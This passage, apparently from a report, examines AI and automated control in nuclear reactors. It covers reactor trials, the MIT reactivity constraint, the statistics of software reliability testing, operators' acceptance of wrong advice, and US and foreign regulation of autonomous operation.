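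SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* combines the remote trial with other research at Purdue and omits Idaho National Laboratory, although the team ran the trial from there. It also dates the trial to July 2026, when the laboratory published its announcement without saying when the trial took place. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, credits engineers at Purdue with the first such adjustment in the United States, whereas the laboratory credits three institutions jointly.

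Purdue University's own account, *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), is more cautious. It came out three days before the laboratory's announcement and says that research at PUR-1 could make remote operation possible for future reactors. It describes the digital twin as a way to experiment without affecting the reactor. That was true of the work it covers, but not of the remote trial, which changed the reactor's power.

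A different project at PUR-1 comes closer to decision support. At a programme review in March, Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, presented a design that first identifies the reactor's state, such as start-up or constant power. Fixed rules then limit the available actions, and a neural network forecasts the result of each one. The software scores each forecast, excludes any action that would exceed a safety constraint and chooses the highest-scoring action that remains. Excluding unsafe actions avoids the flaw in the earlier pump example, where disabling a trip had the lowest expected cost. The test cases Chatzidakis lists include following a changing power demand and detecting falsified sensor signals. Idaho National Laboratory does not say that the remote trial used this design.

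### The MIT reactivity constraint

The remote connection and the learning program were new, but computers had controlled reactor power long before. In the 1980s, John Bernard and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put a digital computer in closed-loop control of the university's 5-megawatt research reactor. They wanted a guarantee that the power would not overshoot its limit, whatever method the computer used to choose control rod movements.

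Overshoot is a danger because the power can keep rising after the rods stop moving. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a small fraction, β, appear seconds later, when certain fission products called precursors decay. If n is the number of neutrons and C the number of precursors, a simplified model is

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ)n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ)n − λC.

Here ρ is reactivity, λ is the decay rate of the precursors, and Λ is the average time between neutron generations. Purdue's twin uses the same equations with six groups of precursors.

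Because Λ is a tiny fraction of a second, n adjusts almost at once to the level at which the right-hand side of the first equation is close to zero. That gives (β − ρ)n = ΛλC. Differentiating this and substituting the second equation for dC/dt gives the relative growth rate of the power:

(1/n)(dn/dt) = (dρ/dt + λρ)/(β − ρ).

The power stops rising when the top of the fraction reaches zero, which happens when the rods remove reactivity at the rate λρ. Let r be the fastest rate at which the rods can remove it. The computer can then halt a rise immediately only if

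ρ ≤ r/λ.

This is the strict form of the constraint. A more permissive form allows extra reactivity if there is enough time to remove it before the power reaches its limit:

(ρ − r/λ)/r ≤ τ ln(P_limit/P).

The left side is the time needed to remove the excess, and the right side is the time until the power P reaches the limit. The reactor period τ is the time in which the power grows by a factor of about 2.7.

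Suppose β is 0.0075 and λ is 0.1 per second, which are close to the values for PUR-1, and the rods can remove 0.00005 of reactivity per second. The computer can halt a rise in power at once if reactivity is no more than 0.0005. If reactivity is 0.001, the reactor period is 65 seconds and removing the excess 0.0005 takes 10 seconds. At 80 percent of the power limit, the computer has 14.5 seconds before the power reaches the limit, which is enough, but at 90 percent it has only about 7. It must therefore start inserting the rods by the time the power reaches about 86 percent of the limit.

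The constraint is conservative because it does not account for the rods slowing the rise as soon as they start moving in. In this example, the power would peak at about 89 percent of the limit. If the real reactivity were 20 percent higher than the computer's estimate, the peak would be about 92 percent. A larger error, or a rod that moved more slowly than expected, could use up the remaining margin. The value of λ also changes with the mix of precursors. Theos and colleagues list decay rates from 0.013 to 2.9 per second for PUR-1's six precursor groups.

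The constraint does not depend on how a controller computes its actions, so engineers can put it between the rods and almost any controller, including one that uses reinforcement learning. This is a stronger safeguard than a good average score in training, but it protects only against overshoot, so a controller could satisfy the constraint and still raise power after a pump had failed.

### Fuzzy rules and fast pulses

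The MIT team also tested fuzzy logic, which turns an operator's rules of thumb into numbers. A rule might be "if the power is low, withdraw the rod." Fuzzy logic lets a reading be partly low and partly normal, so it doesn't need the sharp boundary that ordinary code would. A reading slightly below the target might count as 40 percent "low" and 60 percent "normal". If "low" calls for a withdrawal of 5 millimetres and "normal" for none, the controller withdraws the rod by 0.4 × 5 = 2 millimetres.

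In the 1990s, researchers at the Belgian nuclear research centre applied fuzzy control to the power of BR1, a graphite research reactor. With this method, engineers can read the rules and do not need an exact model of the reactor. But they still have to choose the boundaries and the size of each movement, and smooth control near one power level does not guarantee good control at another. As with finite-state machines, the rules also cover only the situations their designers considered.

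The Transient Reactor Test Facility (TREAT) in Idaho shows how much conventional automation can do. Researchers use it to expose nuclear fuel to short bursts of power that imitate accidents. They specify the burst in advance, and an automatic control system moves special rods to produce it, while a separate system can shut the reactor down. The power can rise to thousands of megawatts within seconds, too fast for a person to control. TREAT ran from 1959 to 1994 and restarted in 2017.

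| Reactor | Task of the control software | Method | What people had already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUR-1 | Reduce small power fluctuations | Control loop, then reinforcement learning | To keep the power steady |
| MIT reactor | Change or hold power without overshoot | Calculated limits on reactivity; fuzzy rules in other tests | The target power |
| BR1 | Control power | Fuzzy rules | The target power |
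| TREAT | Produce a planned burst | Conventional automatic control | The size and shape of the burst |

All these trials tested narrow power-control tasks. The software did not have to find out whether a sensor or a pump had failed, choose an emergency procedure, or decide whether the reactor should keep running. TREAT also shows that speed and high power alone do not make a task suitable for AI, since planning the burst in advance leaves the control system with a well-defined job.

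### What power plants use now

The AI assistants that power plants have adopted work mostly with text. NIVA and similar tools search documents and sort reports, but have no access to plant controls. The owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California chose a document-search assistant from Atomic Canyon, the startup involved in the planned benchmarks for nuclear software. Such tools find passages in procedures, drawings and maintenance records, and staff decide what to do with them.

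Sorting reports takes more judgement. Plant staff write a condition report whenever they find something wrong, from a dripping valve to a failed pump, and someone must decide how urgent the problem is. Software can suggest a category based on earlier reports. If it marks a drifting pressure sensor as routine, the repair may wait, and a crew may later have to diagnose a pump problem from a wrong reading. The mistake can therefore affect a control decision weeks later, even though the software doesn't operate the plant's controls.

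Vendors often advertise how much time their tools save, but these figures are only claims until someone measures them independently. The measurement should run until the user has a correct answer, so that it includes the time spent checking. Suppose a manual search takes 10 minutes, while the software finds a document in one minute and the user needs five more to confirm that it is the current version. The tool saves four minutes, but a vendor that timed only the search could report nine. Searches that end with the wrong document should also count, including the time spent correcting the mistake.

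PUR-1 has an assistant of this kind. Staff can ask it about operating logs, technical specifications and procedures, and it can draw on live reactor data. It displays the passages it retrieved and the steps that led to its answer, which helps users check the source, but the answer can be wrong even when the passage is genuine. Theos and colleagues show it answering a question about the reactor's interlocks but report no error rate. Testers could measure one fairly easily by asking questions whose answers depend on the reactor's state and checking each answer against the specifications.

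More ambitious systems exist mainly as plans. One is ADANES, a nuclear energy system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences has announced. It should not count as a completed trial, because an announcement can show what the designers intend the software to do, but not how often the software makes mistakes or how operators respond to them.

### Why document search says little about control

Suppose a plant's search assistant answers 100,000 questions over three years and staff are satisfied with 98 percent of the answers. This is good evidence that the assistant helps with the questions people normally ask. But almost all of those questions will have come from an office or a maintenance team during normal operation. If only 20 came from a control room during a serious disturbance, the other 99,980 provide little evidence of how the software would perform there. More years of office use would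 not remove this distribution shift.

The tasks also differ in what happens after an error. Someone who asks for a feedwater pump procedure and receives one for a different pump will usually notice the title and search again. If the same software mistakes a small leak for a broken steam line, the screen may show no sign of the error. The crew's response will also affect the next readings, whereas searching for a document doesn't change it.

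User satisfaction is a weak measure even for document search, because users may never discover that a better document existed. Staff may also use the tool for easy questions and ask a colleague about difficult ones, which makes its record look better than if it handled every question.

A poor record at retrieving documents would be more informative than a good one. If an assistant regularly retrieved superseded procedures or confused two units at the same plant, engineers would have strong reason to keep it out of the control room, because advice to a crew depends on the same retrieval step. Plants could collect this evidence now by recording which document the software returned, which one the user needed and whether the user noticed the difference without help.

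## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Suppose a decision-support system handles 100 simulated events without a serious mistake. It might still fail in 3 percent of events, because a system with that failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100 tests. Simple probability gives the number of tests needed to rule out a given failure rate.

### Tests without a failure

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the software fails on an occasion when it is needed. Software passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that p is below some limit, testers need enough tests that software exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

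(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is roughly 3/p, so a claim that is ten times stronger needs ten times as many tests.

| Claim: p is below | Tests at 95% confidence, no failures | Tests at 99% confidence, no failures | Tests at 95% confidence, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

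The 95 percent is the chance that the test rejects software that fails once in 100 events, not the probability that the software is good enough. The test can also reject software that meets the claim. A program that fails once in 1,000 events fails a tenth as often as a claim of 1 in 100 allows, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. A program that fails once in 10,000 events would pass 97 percent of the time.

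### After one failure

If the software fails once in 299 tests, the testers can claim only that p is below about 1.6 percent. They could have supported the 1 in 100 claim despite one failure if they had planned 473 tests from the start. But if they plan 299 tests, see a failure and then extend the run to 473, software exactly at the limit has a 7.6 percent chance of passing, not 5 percent. Testers therefore have to fix the number of permitted failures and the definition of a failure beforehand.

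When safety-critical software fails during a test, developers must usually find and remove the fault, as Littlewood and Wright explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The repaired program is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can add a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the software. The cautious course is to restart the test count from zero.

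Repairs are especially uncertain in a neural network because it has no faulty line of code to correct. Further training may fix one answer but make others worse. For example, the best fine-tuned version of Gemma did slightly worse than the original on exam questions with figures.

### The Sizewell B precedent

Britain's nuclear industry has used this kind of statistical testing on the protection software of Sizewell B, a pressurized water reactor in Suffolk. Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, describes plans for a computer-based primary protection system for all faults and a secondary system without computers for the more likely faults. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* puts the requirement for the primary system at no more than one failure in 1,000 demands.

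The software was controversial. The British Computer Society warned, according to The Independent, that a program of 100,000 lines was too long and complex to be completely reliable. The society wanted the owner to upgrade the hard-wired secondary system.

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to test a representative set of the equipment with a purpose-built test rig. Testers eventually ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the software to support a claim of at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands at 99 percent confidence. The zero-failure rule requires 4,603 demands for that claim. The tests used one of the system's four redundant hardware divisions.

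Protection software suits this method well. Engineers can generate realistic demands from a plant model, the correct response is a trip, and instruments show whether the trip signal came in time. The version under test can also stay fixed. *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, records that tests on version 1 of the protection software for Hinkley Point C, a newer British plant, were for "debugging" only and supported no safety claim. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes the owner's 2017 plan to run 50,000 tests on the final release at 99 percent confidence. If none failed, the tests would support a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands.

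A test at the Dungeness B plant is closer to decision support, because the data processing and control system tested there replaced older equipment for operators' alarms. Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, report 395 tests without a failure, enough for at least 98 percent confidence that the probability of failure is no more than 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 100 is a realistic first claim for software that informs operators.

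### Where AI strains the assumptions

The zero-failure rule assumes that the tests are independent and come from the conditions of real use, that the software does not change, and that a reliable judge recognizes every failure. AI makes each of these assumptions harder to meet.

Testers can produce thousands of events by varying the size and speed of one pump failure. But the software will tend to pass or fail these events together, because they all depend on how it handles pump failures, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated events. Similarly, asking the Salem question in 299 different wordings would test only one situation.

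Distribution shift can undo a claim even when the tests are independent. Suppose 2,995 tests support a claim of 1 in 1,000, but one event in 100 at the plant is of a kind that the tests left out. In the worst case the software fails in every such event, and the overall failure probability is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

or eleven times the claim. More tests on familiar events could never bring this worst case below 1 percent.

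A vendor may replace a language model every few months, and a new prompt, a retrained digital twin or a revised set of searchable procedures also changes the system that the engineers tested. If every change resets the test count to zero, a plant with four updates a year would need about 120,000 failure-free tests annually to keep claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Freezing the version would require far fewer tests.

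The rule still applies to a model whose answers vary, provided that testers use the same settings as the plant. The failure probability then covers both the variety of events and the variation in the answers. It would be a mistake to run one event 1,000 times and count that as 1,000 tests, or to repeat a failed test and keep the better answer. Variation also makes repairs harder to confirm. A model that gets an event wrong one time in ten has a 59 percent chance of getting it right five times in a row, even without a repair.

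The judge's accuracy matters more as the reliability claim gets stronger. Experts can disagree about whether a crew should have reduced power. A judge who wrongly fails 1 percent of good decisions would report about 30 false failures in 2,995 tests. If the judge misses half of the real failures at random, the claim needs twice as many tests. If the judge always misses the same failures, as can happen when the simulator used to train the software also scores its advice, more tests will not reveal them.

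### The limits of testing

Two papers from the early 1990s explain why testing cannot establish extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement for aircraft of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

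Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement would fall to 1.3 years. Operator-level decisions are also infrequent, but a simulated event may take an hour. At that rate, 29,956 tests would take 3.4 years on one simulator, or less than two weeks on 100 simulators in parallel. If the assumptions hold, tests without crews can therefore support claims of this size.

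Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior belief with new evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, after 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

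A good record with earlier products does not supply the missing evidence either. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still an 8 percent chance that the next product misses its target.

A claim of 1 in 1,000 can still be reasonable despite these arguments. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object that later authors wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They add that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubts are now more about the test equipment and how correctness is judged than about the number of tests.

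### Three replies

One reply is that engineers have evidence besides the test results. They may have proved that fixed rules block unsafe advice, or inspected how the developer worked. Kuball (2024) describes British practice, in which statistical testing builds confidence alongside a separate assessment of how the manufacturer made the product.

Such evidence deserves weight, but it is hard to turn into a number. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an assessor wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing. The assessor would have to believe that figure almost completely before the test began.

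*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposes a formal treatment of an expert's doubts about a claim. These doubts can affect the estimated chance of failure more than the claim itself does. Suppose an expert is 95 percent sure that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but doesn't know how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand could be slightly above 5 percent. Successful tests would soon make this worst case implausible, but prior evidence for a new AI model is usually weak because few similar systems have a measured record in control rooms.

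Another reply is to put a simpler, independent safeguard behind the software, so that the software can be less reliable. Sizewell B did this with a hard-wired system. Littlewood and Strigini give the required failure probability for its whole protection system as 1 in 10 million, although the software part needed only 1 in 1,000. For faults that both systems cover, the hard-wired system could supply the remaining factor of 10,000 if the two failed independently. Draft British guidance from 1991 did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

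A second program is a less convincing safeguard. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are intrinsically difficult, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, rejects claims that software systems are completely independent as not believable. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for a fixed limit or a hard-wired trip.

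Developers can also make a narrower claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects, so a useful claim has to be explicit. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. For decision support, a developer might claim only that advice about a single failing feedwater pump, with valid flow readings, breaks an operating limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 events. The software must then withhold advice in all other events, and testers have to measure how often it fails to.

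### When the operator accepts bad advice

The problem of difficult inputs also applies to people. Suppose the software gives wrong advice in 1 percent of events, and operators have a 1 percent chance of missing an error. If the two are independent, wrong advice gets through in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of events, or 1 in 10,000. The correct calculation is

P(wrong advice accepted) = P(wrong advice) × P(accepted, given that it is wrong).

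If operators accept 40 percent of wrong advice, as in the earlier example with 200 decisions, the rate of accepted errors is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 4 in 1,000, which is forty times higher. With 50 important recommendations a year, that means one accepted error every five years instead of one every 200 years.

Multiplying the two 1 percent figures can give the wrong answer even if both are correct. In the following invented case, 2 percent of events are hard for everyone.

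| Events | Share of events | Software is wrong | Operator would miss the problem | Both happen, as a share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |

Automation bias can raise the risk further, because wrong advice may mislead an operator who would have recognized the problem alone. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated guidance in 6 to 11 percent of cases. This shows that advice can create errors, but the figure can't replace the 40 percent because it isn't the share of wrong advice that clinicians accepted. Stein also cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag, so adding a second operator doesn't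 justify multiplying by another 1 percent.

Measuring how often operators accept wrong advice takes many examples of it. If operators accept 8 of 20 wrong recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent. Operators would have to catch 299 wrong recommendations without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 percent. Wrong advice has to stay rare in such a test. If it makes up one recommendation in ten, the test needs 2,990 scenarios, or thousands of hours in a simulator with licensed crews. A plant is unlikely ever to demonstrate that its operators catch wrong advice this reliably, so its safety case should not depend on their doing so.

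### Looking for rare failures

Random tests are inefficient for finding rare failures. If a dangerous combination of faults makes up 1 in 10,000 events, a random set of 2,995 tests has only a 26 percent chance of including it. Testers can instead stage the combination 50 times, or use the worst-case search described for the NAMAC system. Both methods reveal faults that developers can repair and conditions that the software should leave to the crew.

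The raw failure rate from such tests is not the rate to expect at a plant. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, explain that realistic inputs are not enough for an estimate, because it also matters how often each input occurs in operation. Suppose engineers test 500 ordinary events and 500 hard ones, and the software fails in 25 of the hard events and none of the ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 2.5 percent. If hard events make up only 1 percent of real events, they contribute

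0.01 × 25/500 = 0.0005,

or 1 failure in 2,000 events.

This estimate depends on the assumed share of hard events. If they made up 5 percent of real use instead of 1 percent, their contribution would be five times as large. Ordinary events could add much more to the total than hard events do, because they make up 99 percent of real use and 500 tests without a failure show only that their failure probability is below about 0.6 percent. Oversampling hard events helps testers learn about them, but testers still need many ordinary events.

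Testers cannot correct the results of a search in this way unless they know how likely each event was to enter the test. Ten failures found by a search might all come from one situation that will never occur, or from one that occurs every month. It makes sense to search first, repair the faults, freeze the software, and then estimate its reliability with new tests drawn from realistic conditions.

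### One system or two

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, presented at the PSAM18 conference in July, Bye (2026) asks whether risk analysts should treat the AI separately or analyse the human and the AI as one system. He does not answer directly. He expects existing risk analysis methods to remain valid, including human reliability methods that start from the person's role, but he also says developers must validate the total system, whatever technology it contains.

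Bye contrasts AI that answers correctly 94 percent of the time with the failure rates of around 10⁻⁶ that nuclear process control requires. He doesn't say whether those rates are per hour or per demand, so the comparison only indicates the size of the gap. If the requirement is one failure in a million demands, the zero-failure rule calls for about three million tests. Bye suggests that the safety claim could be based on conventional systems instead of the AI, as Sizewell B relied partly on its hard-wired system.

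The calculation of accepted errors is a reason to analyse the operator and the software as one system. Separate tests can measure how often the software is wrong in each kind of event, but measuring the operator's error rate requires people who are looking at that software's actual mistakes. The operator and the software may also depend on the same faulty sensor, and separate analyses could easily count that one fault as two unrelated problems.

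Operators can also decide wrongly when the advice is correct. In the example with 200 decisions, the advice was correct in 180, and operators rejected it and decided wrongly in 4 of those, or 2.2 percent. If that rate held for software with a 1 percent error rate, rejecting correct advice would cause about 22 wrong decisions per 1,000 events, compared with 4 from accepting wrong advice. An analysis of the software's errors alone would leave out those 22.

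Bye doubts that AI will introduce kinds of human failure not already known from automation. That is plausible for a learned controller with a few inputs and outputs, but less so for a language model that can produce a persuasive reason for a wrong diagnosis. The risk model also needs a branch for events in which the software gives no advice. Operators may take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, and a test that counts only wrong recommendations would miss that error.

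## Regulatory requirements and a staged test programme

US law has a licensing system for people who operate reactors but not for software that advises them. The rules that the NRC wrote for people and plant equipment therefore determine what decision software may do at a plant.

### Who may move the controls

Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for existing plants, an owner may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. The Code of Federal Regulations defines controls as apparatus and mechanisms that directly affect reactivity or power when manipulated, which includes control rods but not alarm displays. Both the licences and the exceptions apply to people. For example, a trainee may manipulate the controls under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. For newer plants, this exception appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General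 exemptions*.

These rules do not forbid automation. Many plants already have equipment that moves control rods to hold the coolant temperature steady, and the NRC reviews it as part of the plant's design. Software that moved a rod would need the same kind of review. The rules are less clear about when such equipment starts to do the operator's job. A controller that holds a temperature plainly does not do that job, but software that decides the plant should run at half power might.

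In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as those from the grid or a data centre. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the rules for existing plants explicitly disallow this. A crew can still change power when the grid needs it, but they have to make the change themselves.

### Part 53 and the proposed Part 57

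Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Its section *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines automation as any device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task, which includes both thermostats and language model agents.

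Staffing depends on which of two classes a plant belongs to. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant must meet its safety criteria without any human action, and every other plant is "interaction-dependent". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires a self-reliant plant's safety features to keep working despite credible human errors, including failures to act.

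This matters for decision software because an operator who follows bad advice makes a human error, which a self-reliant plant should already withstand. Bad advice in such a plant could reduce output or damage equipment, but should not disable the safety features. However, the wording covers errors by people, not commands that software sends by itself. A designer who gives the software direct authority should show that the plant can also withstand the worst command the software can send.

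Both classes still need licensed people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a design that lets them start a shutdown immediately "from their location", which seems to allow a control room away from the reactor. A self-reliant plant needs enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually. Applicants must also describe the roles of people and automation, and how the on-shift staff will get help from an engineer in situations that procedures and training do not cover. The engineer must know the plant and hold a relevant degree or professional licence, so a language model could not fill this role, even though help with unforeseen events is a main reason for wanting one.

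Part 53 is more permissive about load following. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may follow load if a licensed operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits can immediately refuse unsafe demands. Any one of these is enough, so an owner could rely on one piece of software to reject unsafe demands from another. But if an emergency requires a step that breaks the technical specifications, a senior operator, or the equivalent at a self-reliant plant, must approve it first, so software could only recommend it.

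The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (May 2026) proposes a new Part 57 that would go further for very small reactors. According to the Commission's summary, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and staffing rules would reflect a smaller role for operators. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The Commission asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation by 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

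Part 57 had probably not become final by early October. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC called a different rule, on reusing government test data, its first major change to reactor regulations since a presidential order to speed up licensing. The rules for larger plants may also change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate 553-page proposal from July.

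### Rules for software that only advises

Advisory software does not operate the controls, so it needs no operator's licence, and the person who acts on its advice remains responsible. Installing it still changes the control room, so a rule known as § 50.59 requires the owner of an existing plant to determine beforehand whether the change needs NRC approval. Approval is needed if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions. Separate cybersecurity rules protect digital systems connected with safety, security and emergency response.

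A tool that summarizes shift logs should pass this evaluation easily. Software that tells a crew when to stop the coolant pumps deserves much closer review, because after Three Mile Island owners had to justify leaving that decision to people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) describes one acceptable way to evaluate changes by their risk. A risk estimate for decision software would have to include how often crews accept the software's mistakes, which an owner can learn only by testing.

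The NRC's own plans for AI mostly concern its office work. At its AI workshop in September 2026, officials described tools that help staff find information and spend less time on administration, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. A new strategy is due within months. The current one, for 2023 to 2027, distinguishes AI that informs people from AI that makes decisions under supervision or alone. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said the agency needs to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. These are sensible questions, but an applicant cannot work out from them how much evidence would be enough.

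### AI in licensing documents

AI is already helping to write the documents that regulators review. In March, the US Department of Energy (2026) described a trial in which software from Everstar converted a safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into the format of an NRC application. The software produced 208 pages in a day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. It also listed missing information, and an expert then checked the result.

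The department praised the document's rigour but did not report how many errors the expert found or how many hours it took to find them. If the check took three weeks, most of the time saved would be lost. The team plans to add a second AI program that compares such documents with NRC guidance. It could catch omissions with little effort, but two language models may miss the same mistake, much as two versions of a program can fail on the same input.

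Errors in these documents can reach the control room. Suppose a safety analysis overestimates what a pump can do, and the plant derives an operating limit from that analysis. A decision-support system that searches the plant's documents would then accurately cite the wrong limit, and a tester who used the same document as the answer key would mark the advice correct. Someone therefore has to check the limits against the original calculations before using them as a standard.

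That work needs experienced reviewers, and the NRC is losing them. According to FedScoop, the White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time posts, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the staff who had left were the most senior and experienced.

### Requirements outside the United States

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint, non-binding principles for AI in nuclear work. The regulators ask developers to build on existing safety engineering and to consider the consequences if the AI fails together with how much autonomy it has. A program that advises on coolant pumps has little autonomy, but its failure could have serious consequences, so keeping a person in charge does not by itself make it low-risk.

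British law sets goals and leaves the owner to show how the plant meets them. The owner must write a safety case, reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, use suitably qualified people for work that affects safety, and control modifications to the plant. For important computer systems, regulators expect evidence of good development as well as independent checks of the finished product, such as Britain's statistical tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency has safety guides on control systems and on human factors, which countries can choose to adopt. Both cover control rooms generally.

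The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Whether advisory software is a safety component depends mainly on whether its failure could endanger people or property. Software that advises on cooling a reactor after a trip probably qualifies. A program that finds maintenance records probably doesn't, partly because the Act exempts some narrow preparatory tasks. Cases in between, such as software that sorts condition reports by urgency, are harder to classify.

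The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and allow effective human oversight. It also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak defence, and a plant would learn more by measuring how often its crews accept wrong advice.

### The dispute over human involvement

Rian Bahran, the Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, gave a talk on AI and nuclear power in Vienna on 3 December 2025. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that one of his slides projected less than 5 percent "human intervention during normal operations". He also described digital twins that would detect small deviations early and recommend actions. Idaho National Laboratory has similar ambitions. *AI for Nuclear Energy Applications* (Ritter, 2025), a slide deck from the following day, lists autonomous operation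 and maintenance as a programme area, and an autonomous reactor with a data centre as its capstone.

The 5 percent figure means little without specifying what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of control actions, ordinary plants may already meet it. A single controller that adjusts a valve every second makes 86,400 adjustments a day, so an operator who made 100 would account for about 0.1 percent. If it is a share of working hours, meeting it would mean a drastic cut in staff. The figure also leaves out disturbances, when operators' decisions matter most.

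In Mammoth Times' *How artificial intelligence could lower nuclear energy costs* (2022), Roberto Ponciroli, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, argues that plants need large crews and extensive upkeep, and that autonomous operation could make them more profitable. The economic case is strongest for small reactors, which have less output over which to spread the cost of staff. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, or perhaps $1 million a year. The table assumes that each reactor produces 90 percent of its maximum output.

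| Plant | Electricity per year | Cost of one post |
|---|---|---|
| One 1,000-megawatt reactor | 7.9 million MWh | $0.13 per MWh |
| One 5-megawatt reactor | 39,000 MWh | $25 per MWh |
| Ten 5-megawatt reactors sharing the post | 394,000 MWh | $2.50 per MWh |

A large plant saves almost nothing by removing an operator, while a microreactor with its own crew could hardly compete. Microreactors can save money by sharing an operator, which might need only conventional automation and reactors that cool themselves. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that licensing rules designed for large plants may add cost to small ones without a matching gain in safety. It also warns that the result will depend on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation.

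One such assumption is that the reactors will need attention at different times. If each of ten reactors needs attention 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at the same time for about 37 hours a year. But a grid failure or a faulty software update could affect all ten together.

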